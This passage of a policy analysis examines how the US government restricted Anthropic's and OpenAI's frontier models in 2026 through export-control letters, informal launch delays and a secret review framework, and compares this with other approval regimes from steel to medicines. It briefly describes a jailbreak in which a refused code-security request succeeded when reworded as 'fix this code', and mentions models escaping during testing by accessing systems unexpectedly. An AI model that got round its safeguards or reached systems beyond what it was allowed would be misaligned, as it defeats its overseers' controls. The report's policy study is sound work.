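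The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, and that those who did join might face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. It also describes a related memorandum of 5 June, in which Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA's conflict of interest is harder to dismiss because, within a week, the president had asked its director to decide which models needed review and had told security agencies to obtain the best ones for themselves.

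### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model with safeguards against misuse for hacking, built on the more capable Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they take effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. Commerce had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

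Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Lawyers disagree about whether export law authorizes these restrictions.

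The letter also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents, but an engineer on a temporary visa could no longer use either model at work without a licence. For those employees, the order made internal use subject to government approval. This was a crude control because it depended on the employee's nationality and not on the work, so American colleagues could continue the same experiment.

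Rozenshtein noted that such a control might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said that, on a broad reading of the letter, any AI company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure, whether they work in the United States or abroad.

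### Two accounts of the security flaw

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does things its safeguards should prevent. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Anthropic gave its version in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, adds details of the company's side.

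| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tester find? | A jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work | A narrow trick that turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known |
| Could other models do the same? | Officials saw these models as unusually dangerous | Yes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale |
| What happened before the letter? | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | Officials gave a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details |
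| Why did the government issue an order? | As a last resort, because the company put its product ahead of safety | Because of a misunderstanding, and without a fair or transparent process |

The two sides seem to have been describing the same trick. According to Rostoum, researchers took open-source code with known weaknesses, added new code with planted flaws, and asked several Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, and the researchers then asked the models simply to "fix this code". The government received the report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it.

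Whether this was dangerous depends on what the trick could make the model do. A model that repairs a flaw also shows the user where it is, which would help an attacker, but people who defend software ask for such repairs every day. The trick would be much more dangerous if it uncovered serious unknown flaws or got the model to write working attack code. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe that kind of danger, while Anthropic said it had seen none and had received only verbal evidence from the government. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the research paper at Anthropic's request, concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Her outside opinion is useful, but Anthropic chose her, and her assessment of the paper can't rule out evidence that the government kept secret.

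An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason for the order, in remarks that Transformer reproduced: the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could end the restriction by fixing the jailbreak if that was the problem, but no change to the model would have been enough if the government needed time to protect its own networks. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the company couldn't tell from it which problem had to be solved.

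The government's motive is also disputed. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later officials restricted a model from OpenAI, which was not feuding with them, and this makes it less likely that the security concern was just a pretext. Anthropic's feud with the government might still explain why it got a letter threatening prosecution while OpenAI got a request. Another possible explanation is that Fable 5 was already on the market and, by the government's account, Anthropic had refused to withdraw it.

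Testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic. The company said it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total to probe Fable's safeguards. Rostoum writes that Anthropic had also complied with the executive order's voluntary framework. But agencies had not yet finished that framework in June, so companies had no agreed terms to rely on. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

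### Eighteen days

On 26 June Lutnick partly reopened access with a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners could also use the model. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

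Mythos 5, the stronger model, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed blocked despite its extra safeguards. The choice makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, since a short list of known organisations is easier to trust than the general public. For two weeks, Anthropic had needed the government's permission before some of its own researchers could use Mythos 5, and it still needed permission for them to use Fable 5.

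Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had accepted security commitments in return for the lifting of the controls. According to DW, these included promises to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

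These terms matter for the question of hold-up, and none of those that became public shows officials asking for an unrelated favour. The promise to look for security risks is closely connected to the dispute over a security flaw. The promise to cooperate could be innocent or could cover almost anything, depending on the details. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That covers more than repairing a jailbreak, but it may have been only a politician's way of announcing a success.

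### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which based this account on unnamed sources, called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Tom's Hardware cited a source who said officials had warned the company against releasing the model without approval.

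OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The company described its situation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI also said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). It was waiting for approval under a process that had no written rules, and its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework did not yet exist (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

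On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. The request had no legal force, but it delayed the launch by 13 days, almost as long as the 18 days that Anthropic's models spent under a legal order backed by criminal penalties. The delay was less disruptive for OpenAI, which could serve its chosen partners throughout and never had to take a product away from existing customers.

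The order against Anthropic probably made refusing a delay look riskier to OpenAI, but nothing public shows how much it affected OpenAI's decision. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI gave in because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. However, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI might therefore have accepted a short delay even without the order, to keep good relations or because it shared the government's concern about hacking.

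On 24 June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that White House officials were also urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. If a company stayed out of the programme, the public would now know about it.

In July, CNBC reported that officials were choosing who would get access to future models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, connects this to a government programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin also reports that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, now needed official approval. The White House said participation was voluntary and denied that it approves companies' releases.

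The report and the denial don't quite contradict each other, because the report was mainly about early customers and the denial was about releases. The executive order already called for companies and officials to choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's two unnamed sources were right, the government had gone from helping to choose the partners to holding a veto over them. While only those partners can use a model, that veto lets the government control who can use it at all.

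### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the deadline in early August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment. Forlini (2026) reported that only participating companies would know the details.

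People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Various officials carry out the review instead of one office, so a company unhappy with a decision may struggle to tell whom to hold responsible. Reviewers must keep the models in highly secure environments and log who uses them.

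One term could matter a great deal for internal AI development. During the 30-day review, employees would have only limited access to the model, but the leaked description doesn't make clear whose employees. If it means government employees, the rule protects the company from officials who might copy its work or use it for their own purposes. If it means the company's employees, a lab could make only limited use of its newest model in its own research for up to a month. The first reading fits better with the other security rules, which protect a model while it is in the government's hands, but the public can't check which is right because the text is secret.

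Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This suggests in August officials were not trying to supervise development, even though the executive order lets developers submit models earlier.

A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A lab can refuse to take part without breaking any rule, but it risks losing the goodwill of officials who buy AI systems, control exports and help to choose trusted partners.

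CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still secret in September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration's public announcements that autumn were about a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire external auditors and have board committees examine the results. Trump praised their "self-policing". The agreement also includes a statement that it may make sense to turn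 these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The agreement originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies accepted some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Each company would form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remained voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

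This agreement covers more of the companies' internal work than the June order does. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the planned controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the summer's escapes, which happened during testing. The government asked for disclosure and outside checks on internal work but did not claim a right to approve it. By December, the strictest federal review applied to models close to release, while the rules for internal work depended on promises.

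### De facto licensing and the denial

Critics called the result de facto licensing, a system that works like a licence requirement although no law creates one. Transformer made this argument within days of the June order, writing that the government now could and would force a model off the market if it thought the model too dangerous. After the framework was complete, the Center for American Progress extended the argument, saying that the president had taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets early access to them and when companies may release them. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they count as one opinion.

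The claim that AI companies needed a licence is only partly right. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic legally needed one to let foreign nationals use two of its models. OpenAI asked the administration and waited until it got an answer, but it could legally have gone ahead without one. The administration could argue that no company needs a licence, since its executive order disclaims any such requirement, Commerce withdrew the only formal restriction after 18 days, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

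In other ways the system fell short of licensing. A normal licensing law specifies who must apply, what they have to prove, who decides and where they can appeal. In 2026 the public had none of this information, although the labs inside the process presumably knew more. Officials could delay a release without justifying the delay against a published standard. A company might reasonably prefer a real licence, and Anthropic came close to saying so on the day it received the letter. Its statement supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

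The Center for American Progress also warned about abuses that could follow. A president might give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while letting a competitor's through. The article offers no evidence that either has happened. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, or that another administration might have done the same, but complains that outsiders would have no way to tell.

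### Leverage without a statute

The restrictions showed most clearly that a government can get much of the leverage of an approval requirement without passing a law to create one. The US government used export-control law to stop two models within hours, and delayed a third by asking for a delay. This weakens the claim that AI companies would not need government permission without an approval law.

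Several of the developments described in the argument that approval turns into control happened within a short time. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. The standards were secret or missing. The government's role also widened, if the CNBC report is right. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each lab has to negotiate alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the lab offers. The bargaining in June fits this description, since Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with Lutnick separately and received different terms.

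No public evidence shows officials demanding something unrelated to security, which hold-up would require. Anthropic and OpenAI were also willing to complain publicly in June. Anthropic disputed the order in detail on the day it arrived, and OpenAI said it didn't want the arrangement to last. Self-censorship might still have grown later, as companies got used to depending on official goodwill.

The case also involves only one government, over a few months when it was improvising its policy. Only two labs had models held back, so there is little basis for comparing what happens to companies that refuse with what happens to those that agree. The motives for the June order are disputed too. If it was mainly part of a feud with Anthropic, it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they liked. If it was an honest response to a dangerous flaw, the government was acting on safety,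 but clumsily, and a better process might have prevented most of the harm.

The government did not take over Anthropic or OpenAI. No shares changed hands in these disputes, and there is no public evidence that officials told either company what to train. The government gained temporary power over who could use the models, but the companies' managers still decided what to build. The only evidence of control over what customers used the models for is that early access was limited to organisations with a defensive purpose.

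The events are also weak evidence about how government approval of internal development would work, because nearly everything the government did concerned release. The exception is the rule about Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that the government could use the same legal tool on internal development with much less publicity. Rozenshtein points out that model weights are the clearest fit for export controls, and that they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses a model over the internet. An order limited to the weights would therefore have restricted only staff who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, without affecting ordinary customers.

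## Have other approval regimes led to state control?

The model restrictions of 2026 lasted only weeks, but governments have decided for decades whether companies may merge, export, broadcast, or sell aircraft and medicines. Officials sometimes gave permission in return for control, money or compliance, but in other cases companies have needed permission for most of a century and stayed in private hands.

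### A golden share in US Steel

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. Its members disagreed about a plan by the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel. President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025 under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president block a foreign takeover that "threatens to impair the national security". The companies sued, arguing that the real reason was political, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*.

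President Trump later allowed Nippon Steel to take over U.S. Steel, but only on conditions. His order of 13 June 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, kept the deal prohibited unless the companies signed a national security agreement and kept complying with it. The agreement had to match a draft that the government sent them the same day. Trump also reserved the power to issue further orders about either company. The government therefore kept its leverage after Nippon Steel paid nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel, because the purchase could become illegal again.

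Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and agreed that most of US Steel's directors, and its chief executive, would be American citizens. The government also received a golden share, a single share with special rights. According to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), US Steel needs the president's consent to move production or jobs abroad, cut the promised investment, buy American competitors, change its name or headquarters, or, in some cases, close plants. While Trump is in office, the company's charter requires written consent from "Donald J. Trump", by name, or from someone he designates. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, which doesn't fit that wording. When the deal closed,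 nobody had published the full agreement.

The administration used the share within three months. US Steel announced in September 2025 that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but would keep paying the roughly 800 workers there. According to the White House, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to block the halt, and the company reversed its decision. US Steel declined to discuss this account, Associated Press reports in *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing steel*.

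In November, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the government's seat on the company's board for as long as he works for the government. Hunton describes the seat as one for an "independent" director. The lawyer may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he works for one of the two departments that signed the agreement.

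A year later, the share was affecting people who had no part in the deal. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes contract talks that the union entered with job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. Labour experts also thought US Steel might be more hesitant to raise wages, because it could no longer freely change its investments if business worsened.

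This is a limited form of state control. The government can overrule a private company's managers on a list of major decisions, but the managers still run everything else. Some of the vetoes fit the official concern about national security, since a foreign owner might let American steelmaking decline. The vetoes over the company's name and over a plant that had made no raw steel since 2023 relate less clearly to that concern. The protections expire in 2027 for Granite City and in 2035 for the other plants.

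The deal was also unusual. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. Hunton calls the golden share unique in the committee's practice and doubts that ordinary applicants will face anything similar.

### A cut of Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, that it needed an export licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. In August the administration said Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the government would take 15% of the proceeds.

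Officials put very little of the deal in writing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in comments reported by Fortune (2025) that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. An official at the export-control bureau told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences didn't mention it either. Former officials doubted that the deal was legal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under those licences, so the government's 15% would have been about $9 million, if it was collected.

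A second, more elaborate arrangement began in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% payment to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the administration arranged the payment. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, which would not normally pass through the United States to reach China. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 required a laboratory in the United States to test them on the way. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States, and exempted most or all chips intended for American use.

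Lawyers could challenge this arrangement on at least three grounds. The payment looks like a licence fee. It also looks like a tax on exports, which the Constitution prohibits. And the tariff law Trump relied on allows the president to adjust imports, while these chips enter the country only because the government requires it. The Congressional Research Service treats all three questions as open. It also points out that the companies may not want to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders did go to court, but only to see company records.

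A legal limit is therefore weak if the only party able to enforce it depends on the official who broke it. The *Koontz* rule against unrelated demands has the same weakness. That case reached the Supreme Court because Koontz refused the water district's terms, but a company that accepts an unlawful deal and profits from it will probably never sue.

Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China later grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but the company then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress, by then interim chief executive, didn't explain why. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share for the quarter would have been $600 million.

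Reviewers may find it harder to refuse approval once the government earns money from granting it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. No public evidence shows that revenue was the reason, and Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for months. But if revenue was the reason, hold-up can make review laxer as well as more political, which is a problem for anyone who wants an approval gate for safety.

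The government got money from Nvidia and AMD, and there is no public sign that it used these deals to help run either company. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the first arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China, Fortune reported.

### Broadcasters and the public interest

American radio and television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Communications Act of 1934 requires the FCC to grant licences, and to allow their transfer in a merger, when this serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". It also bars the FCC from censoring broadcasts. Presidents have nevertheless seen licences as a way to influence the news.

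In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon said on a White House recording that the newspaper would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its television licences. Within months, several groups, some with ties to Nixon, asked the FCC to give them the licences of the *Post*'s two stations in Florida. The *Post* kept both stations and went on reporting. Katharine Graham, its publisher, later put the legal costs at more than a million dollars.

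Events went differently in 2025, when a company that wanted to complete a merger accepted a new check on its journalism. Paramount, the owner of the CBS network, needed the FCC's consent to merge with the film company Skydance. At the time, Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Paramount agreed in early July to pay $16 million to settle the lawsuit, and the FCC approved the merger about three weeks later. Paramount said the two matters were unrelated. Skydance's commitments to the FCC are better evidence because they are on the public record. Skydance promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS.

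That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the matter could go "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owns many local stations, dropped Kimmel's show, and the ABC network suspended it. Nexstar was seeking the FCC's permission to buy a rival, but said Carr had not influenced its decision. After a public outcry, ABC brought the show back in less than a week.

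The *Post* could resist for years partly because a station stays on the air while it defends its licence. A merger can't go ahead until the FCC approves it, and the parties usually have a contract with an end date. The law was much the same in both cases, but delay hurt the challengers to the *Post*'s licences, whereas in the merger it hurt the company seeking approval. For AI, this suggests that it matters a great deal whether a lab may keep using its existing models while it argues about the next one.

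### Registration and golden shares in China

In 2022, China began requiring internet platforms to register their recommendation algorithms. Companies had to file within ten working days after a service started, so the rules required disclosure, not prior approval. In 2023, the government added security assessments for AI services offered to the public. Loesel describes how regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model fitted "core socialist values". Officials thus turned a filing requirement into prior approval, largely by choosing not to complete registrations.

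The Chinese state also holds golden shares in technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese company, which runs the domestic version of TikTok, and gained one of its three board seats. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in early 2023. The ByteDance stake came a year before the algorithm rules, so registration can't have led to it. The stake and the rules probably both come from the ruling party's wish to control what people read.

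Unlike the American proposals, China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in China. As written, the measures controlled public release and did not require permission for internal deployment. A government that cares mainly about speech has little reason to require that permission.

### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses three older American regimes as models for approving AI, including training runs. All three show that a company can depend on government permission for decades without the government taking it over.

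The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft and, separately, the manufacturer's ability to produce copies of it. By law, the FAA must issue a design certificate once the aircraft meets the published standards. It still has extensive power over a company's operations. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 of these aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. This order affected Boeing's business at least as much as the Granite City veto affected US Steel's, but its purpose and what Boeing had to fix were clear to the public. The FAA's worst recent failure was exercising too little control. It had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

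Airlines needed an economic permit as well as a safety permit. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what fares they could charge, and it approved no new major national airline. It applied a "public convenience and necessity" test, close to the one in broadcasting. The airlines remained private, but the government made many of their most important business decisions. The safety permit, required over the same years, left those decisions to the airlines.

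Drug companies in the United States stayed private as the approval rules became stricter. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new medicine after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new medicine worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. The law lists the grounds for refusal and gives the company the right to a hearing and an appeal to a federal court. Human trials, which take place years before a medicine goes on sale, still use the older method, and a company may begin one after 30 days unless the FDA stops it.

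Even this record has become less clean. In 2025 the FDA started giving some companies vouchers for reviews lasting one or two months instead of about ten. Affordable prices were among the criteria, although a drug's price has no bearing on its safety. In November the FDA awarded vouchers for weight-loss drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk on the day both companies announced price cuts they had agreed with the White House.

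American nuclear power moved away from state control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, and companies could take part only as contractors. The 1954 Act allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Private companies now own most of the country's reactors. Each reactor needed one approval for construction and another for operation, and the law provided for public hearings. The government kept some emergency powers, including the power to order licensed plants to operate if Congress declares a war or national emergency.

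The nuclear case is less reassuring about research. The 1954 Act loosened control over power stations, but much knowledge about nuclear weapons was still secret from the moment of discovery, even when a private laboratory discovered it. Mark and Scher treat this secrecy as a precedent for classifying AI research. They expect courts to presume such a rule unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Anyone who cites nuclear licensing as proof that private companies can live with approval should therefore specify whether they want AI regulated like power stations or like weapons knowledge.

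### What separates the two groups

Five differences might explain why some regimes led to bargaining and others mostly did not.

| | Grounds for refusal | Who decides | Applicants | Can a company afford to appeal? | Close to national security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign takeovers (US Steel) | Any threat to national security | The president | Many, but few reach the president | Rarely | Yes |
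| Chip exports to China | National security and foreign policy | Commerce, on terms set by the president | A few chip designers | No, since winning could cost it the licence | Yes |
| Broadcasting | The public interest | Commissioners appointed by the president | Thousands of stations | Over a renewal, yes; over a merger, rarely | Mostly no |
| AI services in China | Safety and political content | The internet regulator | Hundreds | No | Yes |
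| Aircraft safety | Failure to meet published design rules | FAA engineers, with company staff | Very few makers of large aircraft | Yes | Partly |
| Medicines | A list in the law, mainly safety and effectiveness | FDA scientists | Hundreds | Yes, though few do | No |
| Reactors | Safety and security, under detailed rules | A specialist commission | Dozens | Yes | Yes |

The number of applicants does little to explain why some approval regimes have led to state pressure and others have not. Officials have put pressure on the owners of broadcast stations even though thousands of stations hold licences, while the FAA deals with a single American maker of large airliners. Distance from national security explains only slightly more. Nuclear power is one of the civilian technologies closest to weapons, while broadcasting includes late-night comedy, which has little to do with them.

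Specialist staff help only if their findings determine the decision. The FCC has many engineers and economists, and CFIUS has experienced reviewers, but politicians made the important decisions. Appeals help if the company can keep operating in the meantime, as the *Post*'s stations did.

The clearest difference between the groups is the grounds for refusal. Officials bargained where the test was "national security" or the "public interest", and mostly didn't where applicants could look up what they had to prove. The strongest evidence for this comes from the two kinds of airline permit, which covered the same industry in the same period. But the wording of the law can't be the whole explanation. The 1954 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission refuse any licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security", which is about as vague as section 721. The Commission and its successor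 narrowed that test over time through detailed rules and public hearings, so a broad law can work tolerably if the regulator limits its own discretion.

A rival explanation is that the people in office matter more than the rules. Presidents have had the power to block foreign takeovers since 1988, but none before Trump used it to obtain a golden share. Governments licensed exports for decades without taking a percentage of the sales. The US Steel, Nvidia and Paramount cases all date from 2025, under one administration, and no major change in the relevant laws came shortly before them. This suggests that most administrations choose not to use their approval powers this way. It also makes the good record of the FAA and the FDA less reassuring, because part of that record may reflect restraint that a later government could abandon, as the drug vouchers suggest.

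These cases can't show how often approval leads to control, because they aren't a random sample. The golden share became famous because it was unusual among the hundreds of takeovers that CFIUS reviews each year. Secret bargains and demands that companies refused in private are missing from the record. Examining the many other licensing systems, such as those for banks and telephone networks, might lead to a different conclusion.

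None of the seven regimes licensed research inside a company on a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The FDA's control over human trials comes closest, since it applies long before a product exists. But the FDA doesn't require approval for the laboratory chemistry that comes before those trials. A medicine also stays the same while officials study it, whereas an AI lab may retrain a model several times before officials finish reviewing the first version.

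That speed makes the safeguards of the better regimes hard to copy. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, says that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow. But it was largely slow procedures, such as published rules, hearings and appeals, that kept the FDA and the nuclear regulators from overreaching. Smith also noted that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that most of the experts worked in industry and universities. Under those conditions, a regulator would struggle to specify in advance what a lab has to prove. If Congress quickly created an approval requirement for internal development, it would probably begin with a handful of applicants, a national security purpose and a vague standard. That would be closer to the law that produced the golden share than to the one that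 governs medicines.

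## What would it take to nationalize an AI company?

To take over an AI company today, an American president would need an act of Congress authorizing it and money to pay the owners. A government has more options if it wants only control, or only privileged access, which means getting a model earlier, in larger quantities or with fewer restrictions than other customers. Owning 5% of the shares may give a government no control, while the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 without owning any of the company.

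Public ownership of AI companies became a political topic in June 2026. On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a "partnership" (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed 50% government ownership of AI companies. Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks opposed the bill but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives. By July there was talk of the government taking a 5% stake in OpenAI, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) connected to the government's earlier stakes in Intel and US Steel.

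### Access under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main existing law for getting privileged access. It lets the president make a company accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before anyone else's, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government pays for what it orders, and the owners keep the company. A president could use the act to give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a model, or to reserve part of a data centre for it.

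It is much less clear that the government could use the act to make a lab change its model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use it during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic had accepted lawful national security work but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without those limits, and the Pentagon could have argued that it was ordering the same model on different terms. The Pentagon used the supply chain designation instead, which left the question open.

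The act also lets the government demand information. In 2023, President Biden used this power to order developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump later revoked the order. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

### The steel mills

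The most important court case on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, now on behalf of the government. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. The majority held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress, and found neither. Two laws did allow some seizures, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

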